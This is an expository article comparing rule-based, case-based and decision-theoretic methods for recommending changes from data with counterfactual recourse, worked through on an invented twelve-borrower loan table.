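# Recommending Changes from Data: Rule-Based and Case-Based Methods Compared with Counterfactual Recourse

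## The task: from a data set to a recommended change

Recommending changes from data means using past cases with recorded results to work out which change would bring a better result in a new case that is going badly or soon will. The cases can be loans, patients, phone customers or farm fields.

The task grew out of data mining, the part of computer science that searches databases for regularities (papers from the 1990s also call it knowledge discovery). Silberschatz and Tuzhilin (1995), in *On Subjective Measures of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery*, noted that a discovery system can produce a glut of patterns, most of them of no interest to the user. In 2005 He, Xu and Deng, in *Data Mining for Actionable Knowledge*, found that most techniques still did not suggest any action that would raise profit or cut costs, so experts had to work out the actions from the patterns by hand.

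Since 2017 a second group of researchers has approached the task by starting from a decision already made about a person. Computer programs now decide, or help to decide, who gets a loan or a job interview, and rejected applicants want to know what would reverse the decision.

### One lender, twelve borrowers

Suppose a lender has kept a record of each of twelve past borrowers. A record is one row of a data set and lists the attribute values of a person or thing (here an age band, savings and debt) and an outcome.

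| Record | Age band | Savings (thousands) | Debt (thousands) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 30 | 2 | 14 | D |
| 2 | under 30 | 3 | 13 | D |
| 3 | under 30 | 4 | 11 | D |
| 4 | under 30 | 4 | 12 | R |
| 5 | under 30 | 5 | 9 | D |
| 6 | under 30 | 6 | 8 | R |
| 7 | under 30 | 7 | 7 | R |
| 8 | under 30 | 15 | 4 | R |
| 9 | 30 or over | 3 | 12 | R |
| 10 | 30 or over | 2 | 13 | R |
| 11 | 30 or over | 4 | 11 | R |
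| 12 | 30 or over | 3 | 14 | D |

R stands for repaid and D for defaulted. R is the outcome that the lender, and presumably the borrower, wants. The twelve records in the table are invented. They can illustrate how a method works, but they can't support conclusions about lending or about which method does best on real data.

Classification rules are a common way to condense such a table. Each is an if-then statement whose "then" part names an outcome. Rules are easier to find and read when amounts are grouped into a few levels, so here savings of at least 5 thousand and debt of at least 10 thousand count as high. One rule is "if a borrower is under 30 and has high savings, the borrower repays." Records 5, 6, 7 and 8 match the "if" part, and all of these borrowers repaid except the one in record 5.

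Every rule has a support and a confidence. Support is the number or share of records that match both sides of the rule, here 3, or a quarter of the table. Confidence is the share of records matching the "if" part that also have the rule's outcome, here 3 out of 4, or 75 per cent. Both are needed, because a rule such as "if savings are 15, the borrower repays" can have a confidence of 100 per cent and rest on record 8 alone. He and colleagues describe confidence as the strength of a rule and link support to statistical significance, though "significance" is a rather strong word for a support of 3, since one more young saver who defaulted would lower the confidence from 75 to 60 per cent.

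Adding conditions to the "if" part of a rule can make it more accurate. Of the eight borrowers with high debt, four defaulted, so high debt alone doesn't distinguish those who defaulted from those who didn't. Of the four who were also under 30, three defaulted.

A classifier is any procedure that takes the attribute values of a record and returns an outcome or a decision. A set of rules can do the job, and so can a formula. The lender uses a formula:

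score = savings − ½ × debt + 1, plus 4 if the applicant is 30 or over

The lender approves the loan if the score is 0 or more. This is a linear classifier, which multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a cut-off. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) studies the same type of classifier on credit-scoring problems. Record 6 scores 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 and passes. The formula's decision matches what happened on nine of the twelve records. The formula would have rejected record 4, a borrower who repaid, with a score of −1, and approved records 5 and 12, borrowers who defaulted, with scores of 1.5 and 1.

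Ana, who is under 30, applies with savings of 3 and debt of 12. Her score is 3 − 6 + 1 = −2, and the lender refuses her. The borrower in Record 9 had the same savings and debt, repaid, and would score 2. They differ only in age band. Age is a stable attribute, meaning that no action can change it. Savings and debt are flexible, so any advice to Ana must involve changing her savings, her debt, or both.

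### From predicting to recommending

Rules and scores predict outcomes, but a user with an unsatisfactory case also needs to know how to improve it, as Salleb-Aouissi, Trépos and colleagues point out in *From Classification Rules to Action Recommendations*. A doctor who has rules describing ill and healthy patients, for example, must still decide how to cure the ill one. *Extracting Actionability from Machine Learning Models by Sub-optimal Deterministic Planning* (2016) starts from the same need and defines the recommendation as a sequence of actions that leads from the present case to the desired output at the lowest total cost.

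Recommending a change requires a causal assumption that prediction does not, and it is easy to make that assumption without noticing. Savings can predict repayment if the two merely go together, but a recommendation to save assumes that raising savings would lead to repayment. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a thesis on causes and decisions, puts two questions on different rungs of a ladder: how seeing a value should change one's belief about an outcome, and how setting that value would change the outcome. Records of past cases can be used to answer the first question but, in general, not the second. Collecting more records does not help, because for any two correlated quantities one can build a model in which either causes the other, and both models fit the data.

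In the lender's table, one in four of the under-30s with low savings repaid, compared with three in four of those with high savings. Savings may cause the difference, since a borrower who has them can get through a bad month without missing a payment. Or a steady wage may let people both save and repay, in which case Ana's chances of repaying would not change if her sister put money in her account for a week. The table is consistent with both explanations. The four borrowers with high savings are also the same four who have low debt, so nobody could tell from these levels which of the two matters.

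The lender's formula would still approve Ana once her balance rose far enough, because the balance is its only input. So a recommendation to Ana has two possible targets, approval and repayment, and a change can achieve one without the other. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* gives an example. A student answers 5 of 10 multiple-choice questions correctly and fails a calculus exam. Answering A on question 3 and B on question 6 would have raised the mark to 7, a pass, but knowing this won't help with next week's exam. For that, the student should study derivatives and integrals.

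The thesis distinguishes a contrastive explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the decision to come out the other way, from a consequential recommendation, which is a set of actions to take now. A refused loan applicant may ask for both ("why?" and "what can I do?"). The two replies can differ because, in real life, changing one attribute can change others. For example, someone who changes jobs usually gets a different salary without any further effort.

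The contrastive kind is based on counterfactuals. A counterfactual is an altered version of an input on which the classifier would decide differently. If *h* is the classifier and *x* holds Ana's values, a counterfactual is any *x′* with *h*(*x′*) ≠ *h*(*x*). There may be infinitely many, and some would be absurd as advice, such as telling Ana to have savings of a million or to be 45. Choosing among them requires a cost, which is a number for how hard or expensive each change is.

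### Actionable for whom?

In data mining, a pattern is actionable if the user can do something about it to his or her advantage. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin (1996) gave this definition in *What Makes Patterns Interesting in Knowledge Discovery Systems*, and later surveys repeat it. Their 1995 conference paper defined the term in nearly the same words and gave the example of a Professor X, whose students consistently rate the instructor lower than the course. The head of the department can act on this pattern by encouraging X to work on teaching and presentation.

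In their 1995 paper, Silberschatz and Tuzhilin distinguish actionable patterns from unexpected ones, and a pattern can have one property without the other. If only 8 per cent of a class return the evaluation form, where 60 to 90 per cent is normal, the result is unexpected but not actionable for the head of department, who has no influence over response rates. They also stress that interest depends on the reader. Evidence of insider trading, for example, means a lot to a securities regulator and very little to a homeless person in New York. They worked out a mathematical measure for unexpectedness but left actionability for later, so their definition of actionability gives a program no way to check whether a user could act on a pattern.

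The 1996 definition of actionable is also broader than it looks. Suppose the lender finds the rule that borrowers under 30 with low savings default, which has a confidence of 75 per cent in the table. The lender can use this rule to its own advantage by refusing such people, so the rule is actionable by that definition, but it does not help Ana.

In most of the older work, the user is an organisation. He and colleagues define an actionable pattern as one the user can act on to bring the organisation direct benefits, such as more profit. They report that, for marketing, researchers had come to argue that a firm should not only classify customers but also act to move some of them from a less desired class to a more desired one. Such a firm can choose among all the customers in its file. It can also take actions of its own, such as lowering an interest rate, and it pays for them, so it can leave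 alone customers who would cost more to win back than they bring in.

Ana has one record, her own. She bears the burden of any change herself, and she cannot alter the classifier. Ustun and colleagues define recourse from the position of someone like her, as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering input variables that the person can act on. By extension, recourse is also the change itself, which for Ana would turn the refusal into an approval. In their made-up example, a refused applicant receives a list of changes, any one of which would be enough: going from five credit cards to three, cutting current debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account. American law already requires lenders to tell a refused applicant the principal reason for the refusal, but a true reason can still leave the applicant with nothing to do. The list is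 meant to give the applicant changes to act on.

*Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) notes that existing recourse studies mostly ask how the individual would have to change, and usually treat each person alone, although a lender may have many applicants at once and a limited number of loans. Whether the lender could change its offer instead, with a smaller loan or a longer term, is a natural question for research written from the organisation's perspective.

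The two kinds of user can still share a method. *Viewing the process of generating counterfactuals as a source of knowledge* (2023) uses the example of a bank whose classifier predicts which customers will leave. The bank computes a counterfactual for such a customer, just as one would for a refused applicant, to find what it might do to keep them. It can also do this early, for customers the classifier only narrowly predicts will stay.

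### Where the recommended action comes from

Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues sort the older methods into three groups. In the first, experts write the actions beforehand, and a program matches them to what it finds in the data. In the second, a program filters a large set of rules and keeps those worth acting on. These may be association rules, which link attribute values that occur together, or subgroup rules, which describe a part of the population in which an outcome is unusually common. A person then reads the remaining rules and decides what to do. Methods in the third group construct the action itself, typically as an action rule. *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning* (2024) explains that an action rule combines two classification rules with different outcomes and recommends changing the attributes on which they differ.

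Nearest-case reasoning needs no rules. It finds the past record most like the present one among those with the desired outcome, and recommends changes that would bring the present case closer to it. Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues class this as construction of actions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (Salazar, Denton and Salleb-Aouissi, 2022) repeats the three lines but then lists nearest-case reasoning separately. This seems the better choice, since the advice comes from one actual borrower rather than a generalisation over several. Recourse starts from the classifier. It searches for the smallest change in Ana's values that would lift her score to the cut-off. Past borrowers matter only to the extent that they shaped the formula or help to judge whether the new values are realistic.

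The three-way division is one of several, and its appearance in two papers is not independent support for it, because Salleb-Aouissi is an author of both. *Predictive User Modeling with Actionable Attributes* (2013) divides the work on action rules by technique, into association rules, rough sets (a mathematical method for handling categories that the available attributes cannot separate cleanly) and decision trees. A classification by He and colleagues goes by data-mining task, and also by whether the program looks for patterns and then for actions or does both in one optimisation. Someone building a system may well prefer these divisions, but for deciding whether to follow the advice, it is probably more useful to know who or what produced the action: an expert with a list, a reader of rules, a pair of rules, an earlier borrower, or the lender's own formula.

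## Deciding what can change and what each change costs

Whether a person or a program produces the advice, someone must first decide which columns of the table it may change and how heavily each change should count against a recommendation. Neither decision can be made from the records alone. The lender's table includes both Ana's age band and her savings, and a program with no restrictions would change either one.

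### What can change

Ras and Wieczorkowska (2000), in *Action-Rules*, classified attributes as stable or flexible from a bank's point of view. Age, marital status and number of children are stable because the bank cannot change them, and an interest rate is flexible because the bank can change it. The classification depends on who is acting. A customer can marry but cannot set their own interest rate, so the bank's list would need revising before Ana could use it.

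Decision-tree researchers make much the same distinction using different terms. Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues report that Ling, Yang and their co-authors call an attribute hard if nobody can change it and soft if a company can change it at a reasonable cost.

People who build these systems have a reason to want many flexible attributes. A stable attribute can limit whom a rule applies to, but a rule can never recommend changing it, so Ras and Wieczorkowska's algorithm favours rules with few stable attributes.

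Age fits neither list very well. Tzacheva and Ras (2003), in *Discovering Non-Standard Semantics of Semi-Stable Attributes*, call age and height semi-stable because they change predictably with time, without anyone acting. When Ana turns 30, the lender's formula will give her a score of 2 with the same savings and debt. Waiting until then is decent advice if she is 29 but useless if she is 22, and the table gives only her age band, which doesn't distinguish the two.

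Tzacheva and Ras also propose treating some semi-stable attributes as flexible. Whoever entered the data may have recorded a middle-aged customer as "young" because the customer behaves like a young person, and behaviour can change. They look for such interpretations by comparing columns (for example, to find a height that doesn't fit the person's number of cousins) and by comparing databases. In a test on thirteen insurance data sets, the action rules that also used the reinterpreted attributes usually had higher confidence. That is weak support, since a program with more columns to choose from will tend to find stronger rules whether or not anyone can act on them. Renaming the column "behaviour" would be safer, because the rules would then not recommend changing a customer's age.

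### Putting a price on a change

Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues object that two lists are too crude, because a doctor would rather prescribe medicine than advise surgery, yet both count as flexible. Changes are therefore also assigned costs, which come in several forms.

The most direct is a cost matrix, one for each attribute, with a row for every current value and a column for every new one. Raś, Tzacheva and Tsay, in *Discovery of Interesting Action Rules*, write ρ(*v*, *w*) for the average cost of moving an attribute from *v* to *w*, and add up the entries for all the changes in a rule:

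cost(*r*) = ρ(*v*₁, *w*₁) + ρ(*v*₂, *w*₂) + … + ρ(*v*ₚ, *w*ₚ)

They call the rule feasible if this sum is smaller than ρ(*k*₁, *k*₂), the cost of moving the outcome itself from the worse class to the better. Experts supply the costs. If a change is impossible for even one of the records that have the old value, its cost is infinite for all of them. One borrower who cannot save would rule out saving for Ana too. An attribute with ten values also needs ninety entries, which is a lot to ask of an expert.

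A distance with weights needs only one number per attribute. Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues use the generalised Minkowski metric, which Ichino and Yaguchi published in 1994:

*d*ₚ = [ (*w*₁ψ₁)ᵖ + (*w*₂ψ₂)ᵖ + … + (*w*ₙψₙ)ᵖ ]^(1/*p*)

Here ψᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how far the old and new values of attribute *i* lie apart, and the weights *w*ᵢ are positive and add up to 1. If *p* is 1 the weighted differences simply add up, and a larger *p* lets the biggest one dominate. For two single numbers ψ is the gap divided by the attribute's whole range. Rules usually give ranges or sets of values, *a* and *b*, and for those

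ψ = ( |*a* ⊔ *b*| − |*a* ∩ *b*| + γ(2|*a* ∩ *b*| − |*a*| − |*b*|) ) / |whole range|

where *a* ⊔ *b* is the shortest stretch covering both, or for categories their union. The bars mean length (or number of categories), and γ, from 0 to 0.5, adjusts for how wide *a* and *b* are themselves.

Their application was pesticide in streams. They set the weights by the amount of work a change would take:

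| Attribute | Weight |
|---|---|
| Spraying before or after the plants come up | 0.001 |
| Which pesticide | 0.003 |
| Share of the river bank with a hedge | 0.006 |
| Shape of the catchment area | 0.33 |
| Organic matter in the soil | 0.33 |
| Wetness of the climate | 0.33 |

DAKAR, a program that searches a rule set for small changes, ranked two recommendations highest for one badly polluted case. Both were to spray early and switch pesticide, and one also added a hedge along 90 per cent of the bank. The predicted quality was nearly the same, but the distance was 0.002 without the hedge and 0.005 with it, so an expert could reasonably leave the hedge for later.

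A weight of 0.33 is high, but it still allows changes to climate. Climate runs from 1 to 5, so making it one step drier adds 0.33 × ¼, or about 0.08, to the distance. DAKAR accepts any change below a distance limit that the user chooses, and the researchers tested limits from 0 to 0.5. As the limit rose, more of the recommendations reduced pollution in their simulator. Some of that improvement may have come from recommendations that included better weather.

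Salazar and colleagues rule out changes to attributes such as family history by giving them infinite weight. Their program minimises the sum of *W*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)² over all attributes, so it never changes an attribute whose *W*ᵢ is infinite. Weights that have to add up to 1 can't be infinite, so a user of the Minkowski metric must delete the forbidden changes separately.

Percentiles avoid the question of units. Let *Q*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) be the share of people whose value of attribute *i* is no higher than *x*ᵢ. The maximum percentile shift, which Salazar and colleagues take from Ustun and colleagues, is the largest value of |*Q*ᵢ(*x*′ᵢ) − *Q*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)| over all attributes, and it comes out the same in pounds and in kilograms. Their log percentile shift adds up, over the attributes,

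|log( (1 − *Q*ᵢ(*x*′ᵢ)) / (1 − *Q*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)) )| + |log( *Q*ᵢ(*x*′ᵢ) / *Q*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) )|

which makes changes near the top or bottom of the population dearer. Going from the 50th to the 55th percentile costs 0.20, and from the 90th to the 95th 0.75. (Salazar and colleagues also write that the second move costs more than falling from the 90th to the 80th. By the formula as printed it costs slightly less, 0.75 against 0.81.)

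Ana could bring her score from −2 to exactly 0 by either saving another 2 thousand or paying off 4 thousand of debt. The costs below use the twelve borrowers as the population.

| Measure | Save 2 more | Pay off 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 2 | 4 |
| Share of the range | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Percentile shift | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Log percentile shift | 1.44 | 1.79 |

Saving is the smallest change on every line, though by very different margins. Its share of the range is so low mainly because record 8 has savings of 15, which stretches the range to 13. If that record had savings of 8, the share would rise from 0.15 to 0.33, while the percentile shift would stay the same. The maximum percentile shift counts only the largest shift, so a plan in which Ana saved 2 thousand and also paid off some debt might score the same as saving alone.

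All the distances in the table are symmetric, so changing *x* to *x*′ costs the same as changing it back. Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues concede that this makes no sense for age, which can only rise. It is also misleading for money, because Ana could reduce her savings from 5 to 3 in an afternoon but would need longer to build them back up. A cost matrix can hold a different number for each direction, whereas a distance needs one-way rules added by hand.

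A large change may also require a different action from a small one. Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues point out that diet and exercise are sensible advice for a patient who needs to lose 2 kilograms but impractical for one who needs to lose 80. A doctor might treat the second patient with drugs or surgery. Scaled to a range of 40 to 120 kilograms, the two changes measure 0.025 and 1, a ratio of 40, or 1,600 if the differences are squared. Neither ratio reflects the difference in treatment. Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues use the example to argue for a distance measure, but it seems to be at least as good an argument for assigning costs to actions instead of attributes.

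### Who sets the numbers

In most of this work, experts decide what can change and how hard each change is. Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues call choosing the weights the most important difficulty for the user. For example, they compared changing a farmer's spraying date with changing the pesticide by the work involved, but comparing them by the time required might reverse the order. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* adds that the usual cost function stays fixed once a system is running, so feedback from applicants cannot correct it.

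Madaan and Bedathur (2026), in *Follow the Herd*, try to do without experts. They take records of the same people over several years and treat common changes as cheap:

cost(*x* | *x*ₚᵣₑᵥ) ∝ −log *p*(*x* | *x*ₚᵣₑᵥ)

where *p* is the probability that someone in position *x*ₚᵣₑᵥ moves next to position *x*. If half the people in Ana's position saved another 2 thousand within a year, the price would be 0.69. If one in twenty paid off 4 thousand, it would be 3.0. Direction takes care of itself here, since growing a year older is certain and costs nothing, while growing younger never happens and costs infinity.

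How often people make a change doesn't show how easy it is, though. Many people in debt fall further into it, and a change may be rare only because few people had a reason to make it. The lender would also need records of its borrowers over time, but its table lists each borrower only once. Madaan and Bedathur report lower costs than earlier methods on three data sets, but the histories in all three were wholly or partly artificial, and a human expert wrote the functions used to measure the costs.

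The alternative is to ask the person. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) begins with a pilot in which 20 online workers imagined having been refused a loan and chose 20 times between two sets of changes. One set was closer by plain distance, and the other was closer once the researchers had weighted each change by difficulty. The workers picked the second only 36 per cent of the time, so the expert weights did worse than no weights. The workers' comments suggest why. One would rather have moved from a private employer to the government than asked for a smaller loan, but the researchers had weighted the job change as harder.

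In the main study, 41 people each sat through two interviews of about an hour. In the first, they made 25 such choices, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers. The model gives each attribute a strength β and sets the probability that the person would rather change attribute *i* than *j* at e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ). The weight on an attribute is −β, so changes the person dislikes get larger weights. In the second interview, participants chose between the option closest by plain distance and the one closest by their own weights. They chose the second 80.2 per cent of the time.

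A personal weight could easily matter for Ana. When changes are measured by share of the range, paying off debt becomes the easier route once saving is weighted more than 2.6 times as heavily as paying off debt. That might be the case if she owed most of the 12 thousand to a parent willing to forgive some of it.

The interviews also revealed limits that weights cannot express. One participant did not think income could rise by more than 20 per cent without a new job. Only 32 of the 369 choices designed to find such limits gave the participant two acceptable options, and the personal weights predicted 27 of those. The researchers warn that they built the two-stage model, which applies limits first and then weights, on the same data. They recruited participants largely through student mailing lists and acquaintances, and the participants chose for an imaginary applicant.

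Before computing anything, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, ask people to mark what they cannot change and to rank or score the rest by difficulty. The scores become personal weights *w*ᵤ,ᵢ in the cost Σ *w*ᵤ,ᵢ · cost(*x*ᵢ).

Marking fewer attributes as changeable can reduce the number of people for whom a working change exists. On semi-artificial loan data, an exhaustive search found one for 96 per cent of people when four attributes could change, 54 per cent when two could and 22 per cent when only one could. The search accepted only plausible results, meaning those at least as typical of the data as the person's starting point. A faster neural-network solver found a change for 84 per cent of people when one attribute could change, but only 26 per cent of its results were plausible. For some people there may be no permitted change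 that works, and for certain classifiers a program can prove this.

Rankings did less damage. The faster solver recommended at least one of their hardest changes to 85 per cent of people when it ignored the rankings, and to 3 to 4 per cent when it used them. Even that small share matters if a change ranked "hardest" is actually impossible, so a lender would have to ask Ana both which changes are impossible and how hard the others are. A computer drew all the preferences in these experiments at random, so the figures show how limits affect the search but not how many limits real applicants have.

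Asking a language model would be cheaper than asking applicants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tested language models as stand-ins, using 200 plans for 39 rejected applicants. GPT-5 mini gave higher willingness ratings to plans closer to the applicant's present position, with a rank correlation of 0.50. Choudhury and colleagues report that Tominaga and colleagues, who put such plans to human participants in 2024, found no correlation between willingness and distance. The two studies used different plans, but a model whose ratings depend on distance would bring back a measure that did not track people's willingness.

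### How mistakes show

Sýkora and Kliegr (2020), in *Action Rules*, ran their software on the passenger list of the *Titanic*, with boarding port, fare and class marked as flexible. Under one of the resulting rules, a woman travelling third class from Southampton should instead board at Cherbourg and travel first class. The rule combines two classification rules, which show that 55 per cent of the women who boarded at Southampton in third class died and 86 per cent of those who boarded at Cherbourg in first class survived.

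For a woman aged 32 to 48, the program estimates an uplift, or added chance of survival, of 3 per cent for changing class and 6 per cent for changing both class and port. The port therefore adds as much to the estimate as the class does. But all the passengers were on the same ship when it sank, so the port more likely stands in for something else about the people who boarded there, perhaps their wealth. The rule's support, confidence and uplift all look respectable. The software checks that flexible attributes change and stable ones stay the same, but the mistake was in the user's list of which attributes were flexible. Sýkora and Kliegr themselves think the rule is better suited to a "what if" explanation than to advice.

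A column that looks flexible can also depend on a stable attribute. Suppose the lender adds the length of each applicant's credit history and marks it flexible, since anyone can build one up. Nobody under 30 has a twenty-year history, so a younger applicant could follow a recommendation to have one only by getting older. For a similar reason, one of Choudhury and colleagues' participants rejected any plan with a credit score above 780, which would take years of punctual payments. With records that follow people over time, the lender can check, without much expertise, whether anyone of Ana's age has ever made the recommended change in the time she has.

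The same problem arises in Ana's table with record 9, the older borrower who had her exact savings and debt and repaid. Leaving age out of the distance, because it cannot change, puts record 9 at distance 0, and the advice is to change nothing. If age has a small weight, less than about a thirteenth of the weight on savings, record 9 is still the nearest borrower who repaid, and the advice is to be 30. Only an infinite weight on age excludes record 9. The nearest borrower who repaid is then record 4, who was under 30 with savings of 4 and debt of 12, and whom the lender's formula would have refused.

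## Matching patterns to a list of actions drawn up beforehand

Marking columns as changeable is one way to keep advice realistic. Another is to have experts list the possible actions, then use data mining to find when each is worth taking. The actions don't have to correspond to columns in the table. A lender can list "ask for a guarantor" even if its table records nothing about guarantors. A search through Ana's savings and debt would never suggest that.

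### Departures from a norm

KEFIR, the Key Findings Reporter, was an early system of this kind for health-care data. It compared indicators, such as the average length of a hospital stay, with expected values and grouped related deviations into findings. Piatetsky-Shapiro and Matheus (1994) argued in *The Interestingness of Deviations* that a finding is as interesting as the benefit expected from acting on it.

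Before KEFIR runs, experts sort the possible findings into types and write a rule for each type, giving a remedy and the probability that it will succeed. According to Silberschatz and Tuzhilin, KEFIR picks the matching rule with the highest probability of success, then estimates the saving from bringing the indicator back to its norm.

KDnuggets' *Overview Report*, a sample of KEFIR's output from 1995, covers one group of insured people and lists five findings.

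| Finding | Extra cost if the trend continues | Expected payoff | Projected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer stays, all inpatients | $2.3 million | 30% | $699,000 |
| Longer stays, mental health | $632,000 | 80% | $505,000 |
| Longer stays, high-cost cases | $956,000 | 40% | $383,000 |
| More high-cost admissions | $505,000 | 50% | $253,000 |
| Higher payments, high-cost behavioural cases | $282,000 | 60% | $169,000 |

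The projected saving is the extra cost multiplied by the expected payoff. Mental-health stays had lengthened from 9.5 days to 72.0, against an expected 11.2, and the prepared remedy was closer review of patients while they are still in hospital. This finding ranks above the high-cost stays, which were projected to cost 50 per cent more than the mental-health stays, because the experts were more confident in the remedy. If they had put its chance of success at 60 per cent instead of 80, the saving would have been $379,000 and the high-cost stays would have ranked higher.

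The calculation also attributes the whole return to normal to the remedy. A few very long admissions could raise the average from 9.5 days to 72, and it might then fall even if no one reviewed anything. Some of the remedies are also only loosely connected to the problem. For example, the advice for the rise in high-cost admissions includes telling drivers about seat belts.

A lender could copy KEFIR's design. Five of the twelve borrowers (42 per cent) defaulted, so the 75 per cent default rate among under-30s with low savings would count as a deviation. The system would then recommend whatever remedy the lender's experts had assigned to defaults among young borrowers. But KEFIR is hard to transfer to other fields. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin point out that it handles only departures from a norm, needs a small, fixed set of finding types, and estimates benefits using assumptions specific to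 health care.

### A tree of actions

A supermarket manager has too many possible actions for one short list. Adomavicius and Tuzhilin (1997), in *Discovery of Actionable Patterns in Databases*, proposed arranging them in a tree, with general actions at the top and specific ones below. The manager's actions are divided into stocking, promotion, advertising and customer-related actions. Stocking is divided into arranging the shelves and deciding what and when to buy. The manager can base the buying decision on sales statistics, the season or customer demographics.

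The user then attaches patterns to the nodes. One pattern for the demographics node is the rule that families with children under six buy sweets, with a confidence of 55 per cent and a support of 1 per cent. Attaching rules one at a time would take too long, so the user can instead attach a data-mining query, which is a request for all patterns of a certain form. For the same node, the query finds every rule linking the ages of customers' children to the product categories those customers buy, with at least 50 per cent confidence and 1 per cent support. The shelf-arranging node has a query for categories that sell together.

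A program visits every node of the tree, runs the queries there and stores the results with the action they relate to. Adomavicius and Tuzhilin implemented the tree as ordinary computer folders, one per action, with the queries and results as files inside. A manager who is about to plan the shelves can also run only the queries in the shelf-planning branch.

Sales data change daily, and rerunning every query each night would take a lot of computation, so each query has a trigger. When new data arrive, the program samples the patterns that the query found earlier and measures how much their confidence or support has changed. It reruns the query only if the change is large. This method can miss new patterns, because the old ones may hardly change when a new one appears. For example, if families with teenagers suddenly started buying cereal, the rules about toddlers and sweets could stay the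 same.

The manager, not the tree, decides which action suits a pattern. Tuzhilin and Adomavicius's patent, *Method for determining actionable patterns in a database*, gives the example of a shop whose records contain more families with young children than before. Such families have bought more sweets in the past, so the shop will probably want to stock more. That is sensible, but the manager can't tell from the 55 per cent figure whether the shelves were ever short of sweets. Adomavicius and Tuzhilin chose not to define what an action means or does, because they found the notion too subjective and too varied between applications.

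The lender would have the same problem. Its tree might have nodes for refusing an applicant, asking for a guarantor and offering a smaller loan, and the rule predicting default for under-30s with low savings would belong under all three. To choose among them, the lender would need to know what each action is worth.

### The action with the highest expected payoff

Elovici and Braha (2003), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Data Mining*, judge a classifier by the money earned from acting on its predictions. The user supplies a payoff for every combination of action and true outcome. The classifier's past errors show how likely each outcome is after each prediction, and the user takes the action with the highest average payoff.

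For Ana, the probability comes from the lender's own formula. It would have refused four of the twelve past borrowers, records 1 to 4, and three of them defaulted. So a refused applicant has a 0.75 chance of defaulting. Of the eight it would have approved, two defaulted, a chance of 0.25. With some invented payoffs, the choice looks like this:

| Action | If the borrower repays | If the borrower defaults | Expected, refused applicant (Ana) | Expected, approved applicant |
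|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend | +1,000 | −4,000 | −2,750 | −250 |
| Lend with a guarantor | +600 | −100 | +75 | +425 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ana's entry for the guarantor is 0.25 × 600 − 0.75 × 100 = 75. This is slightly better than refusing her, but the advantage is more sensitive to the payoffs than to the probability. Her chance of default could rise from 0.75 to 0.857 before refusal became the better choice. But if guarantors sometimes failed to pay, and the average loss on a default rose from 100 to 250, the expected payoff would be −37.5.

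The last column shows that lending to everyone the formula approves loses an average of 250 per borrower, even though the formula is right about nine borrowers in twelve, because one default loses as much as four repaid loans earn. Asking for a guarantor is the best action whether the formula approves or rejects a borrower, so at these payoffs the lender would do the same without it.

Elovici and Braha compute the average for a whole policy with a matrix formula, which Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues give as

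EU = trace(*P D U* Π)

*P* gives the classifier's probability of making each prediction for each true outcome. *D* records which action follows each prediction, *U* holds the payoffs, and Π has the share of each true outcome on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The trace is the sum of the product's diagonal entries. The lender's present policy, which is to lend when the formula approves and refuse otherwise, has an EU of −167 per applicant. Asking every applicant for a guarantor would have an EU of +308.

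The same formula can be used to rank classifiers before the payoffs are settled. Let *P* and *Q* be the error tables of two classifiers. By a 1951 theorem of Blackwell's, *P* does at least as well as *Q* for every possible set of payoffs and outcome shares exactly when *Q* = *PM* for some table *M* whose entries are probabilities and whose rows each add up to 1. Roughly, this means one could imitate the worse classifier by randomly relabelling the better one's predictions. For many pairs, neither classifier passes this test against the other, and the choice then depends on the payoffs.

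The hard part is getting the outcome probabilities and payoffs. *Theory of actionable data mining with application to semiconductor manufacturing control*, a later paper that applies the approach to a chip-making line, acknowledges that in many applications these are neither fixed nor exactly known.

The payoff model also assumes that Ana's chance of defaulting is 0.75 whatever the lender does. The guarantor protects the lender if she defaults, but may well also make her less likely to default, since somebody whose mother has signed for the loan has an extra reason to pay. A lender who wants to improve her chances of repaying needs a model of how its actions affect them.

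### Tables of influence

In *Mining Patterns That Respond to Actions*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2005) ask the expert only how each action affects the attributes, which is the easy part of linking actions to outcomes. The expert enters these effects in an influence table with a row for each action and a column for each attribute. The data supply the link from attributes to outcome.

The attributes must have a few ordered levels, such as scores from 0 to 6. An entry [*a*, *b*] with *a* smaller than *b* means that the action can raise any value *f* in that range to somewhere between *f* and *b*. If *a* is larger than *b*, the action can lower *f* to somewhere between *b* and *f*. An empty entry means that the action does not affect the attribute. The expert does not have to say how far the value will move. When several actions affect one attribute, the program merges their ranges.

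To predict the result, the program averages the outcomes of the past records that lie within the range the action could reach. The estimated gain is this average minus the present outcome. Jiang and colleagues call these records role models, and here they are a whole population rather than one similar case.

Suppose the lender offers a savings plan that its staff believe can raise savings of 2 to 6 thousand to any amount up to 6 thousand. Ana has 3 thousand, so she could end up with 3 to 6 thousand. Five under-30s in the table have savings in that range (records 2 to 6), and two of them repaid. Her estimated chance of repaying under the plan is 40 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for under-30s with low savings, the group she matches now.

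The estimate depends heavily on which attributes go into the pattern. If Ana's debt must also stay at 12, only record 4 qualifies, and the estimate jumps to 100 per cent. Requiring a minimum number of role models prevents this, but it doesn't exclude record 2, a defaulter with exactly Ana's savings, who counts as a role model because the range starts at that amount.

Jiang and colleagues use the estimates to grow a decision tree. At each step the program splits the customers on the attribute that most increases the total gain from acting on them, and it stops when no split would increase it further. A new customer then gets the set of actions for their branch.

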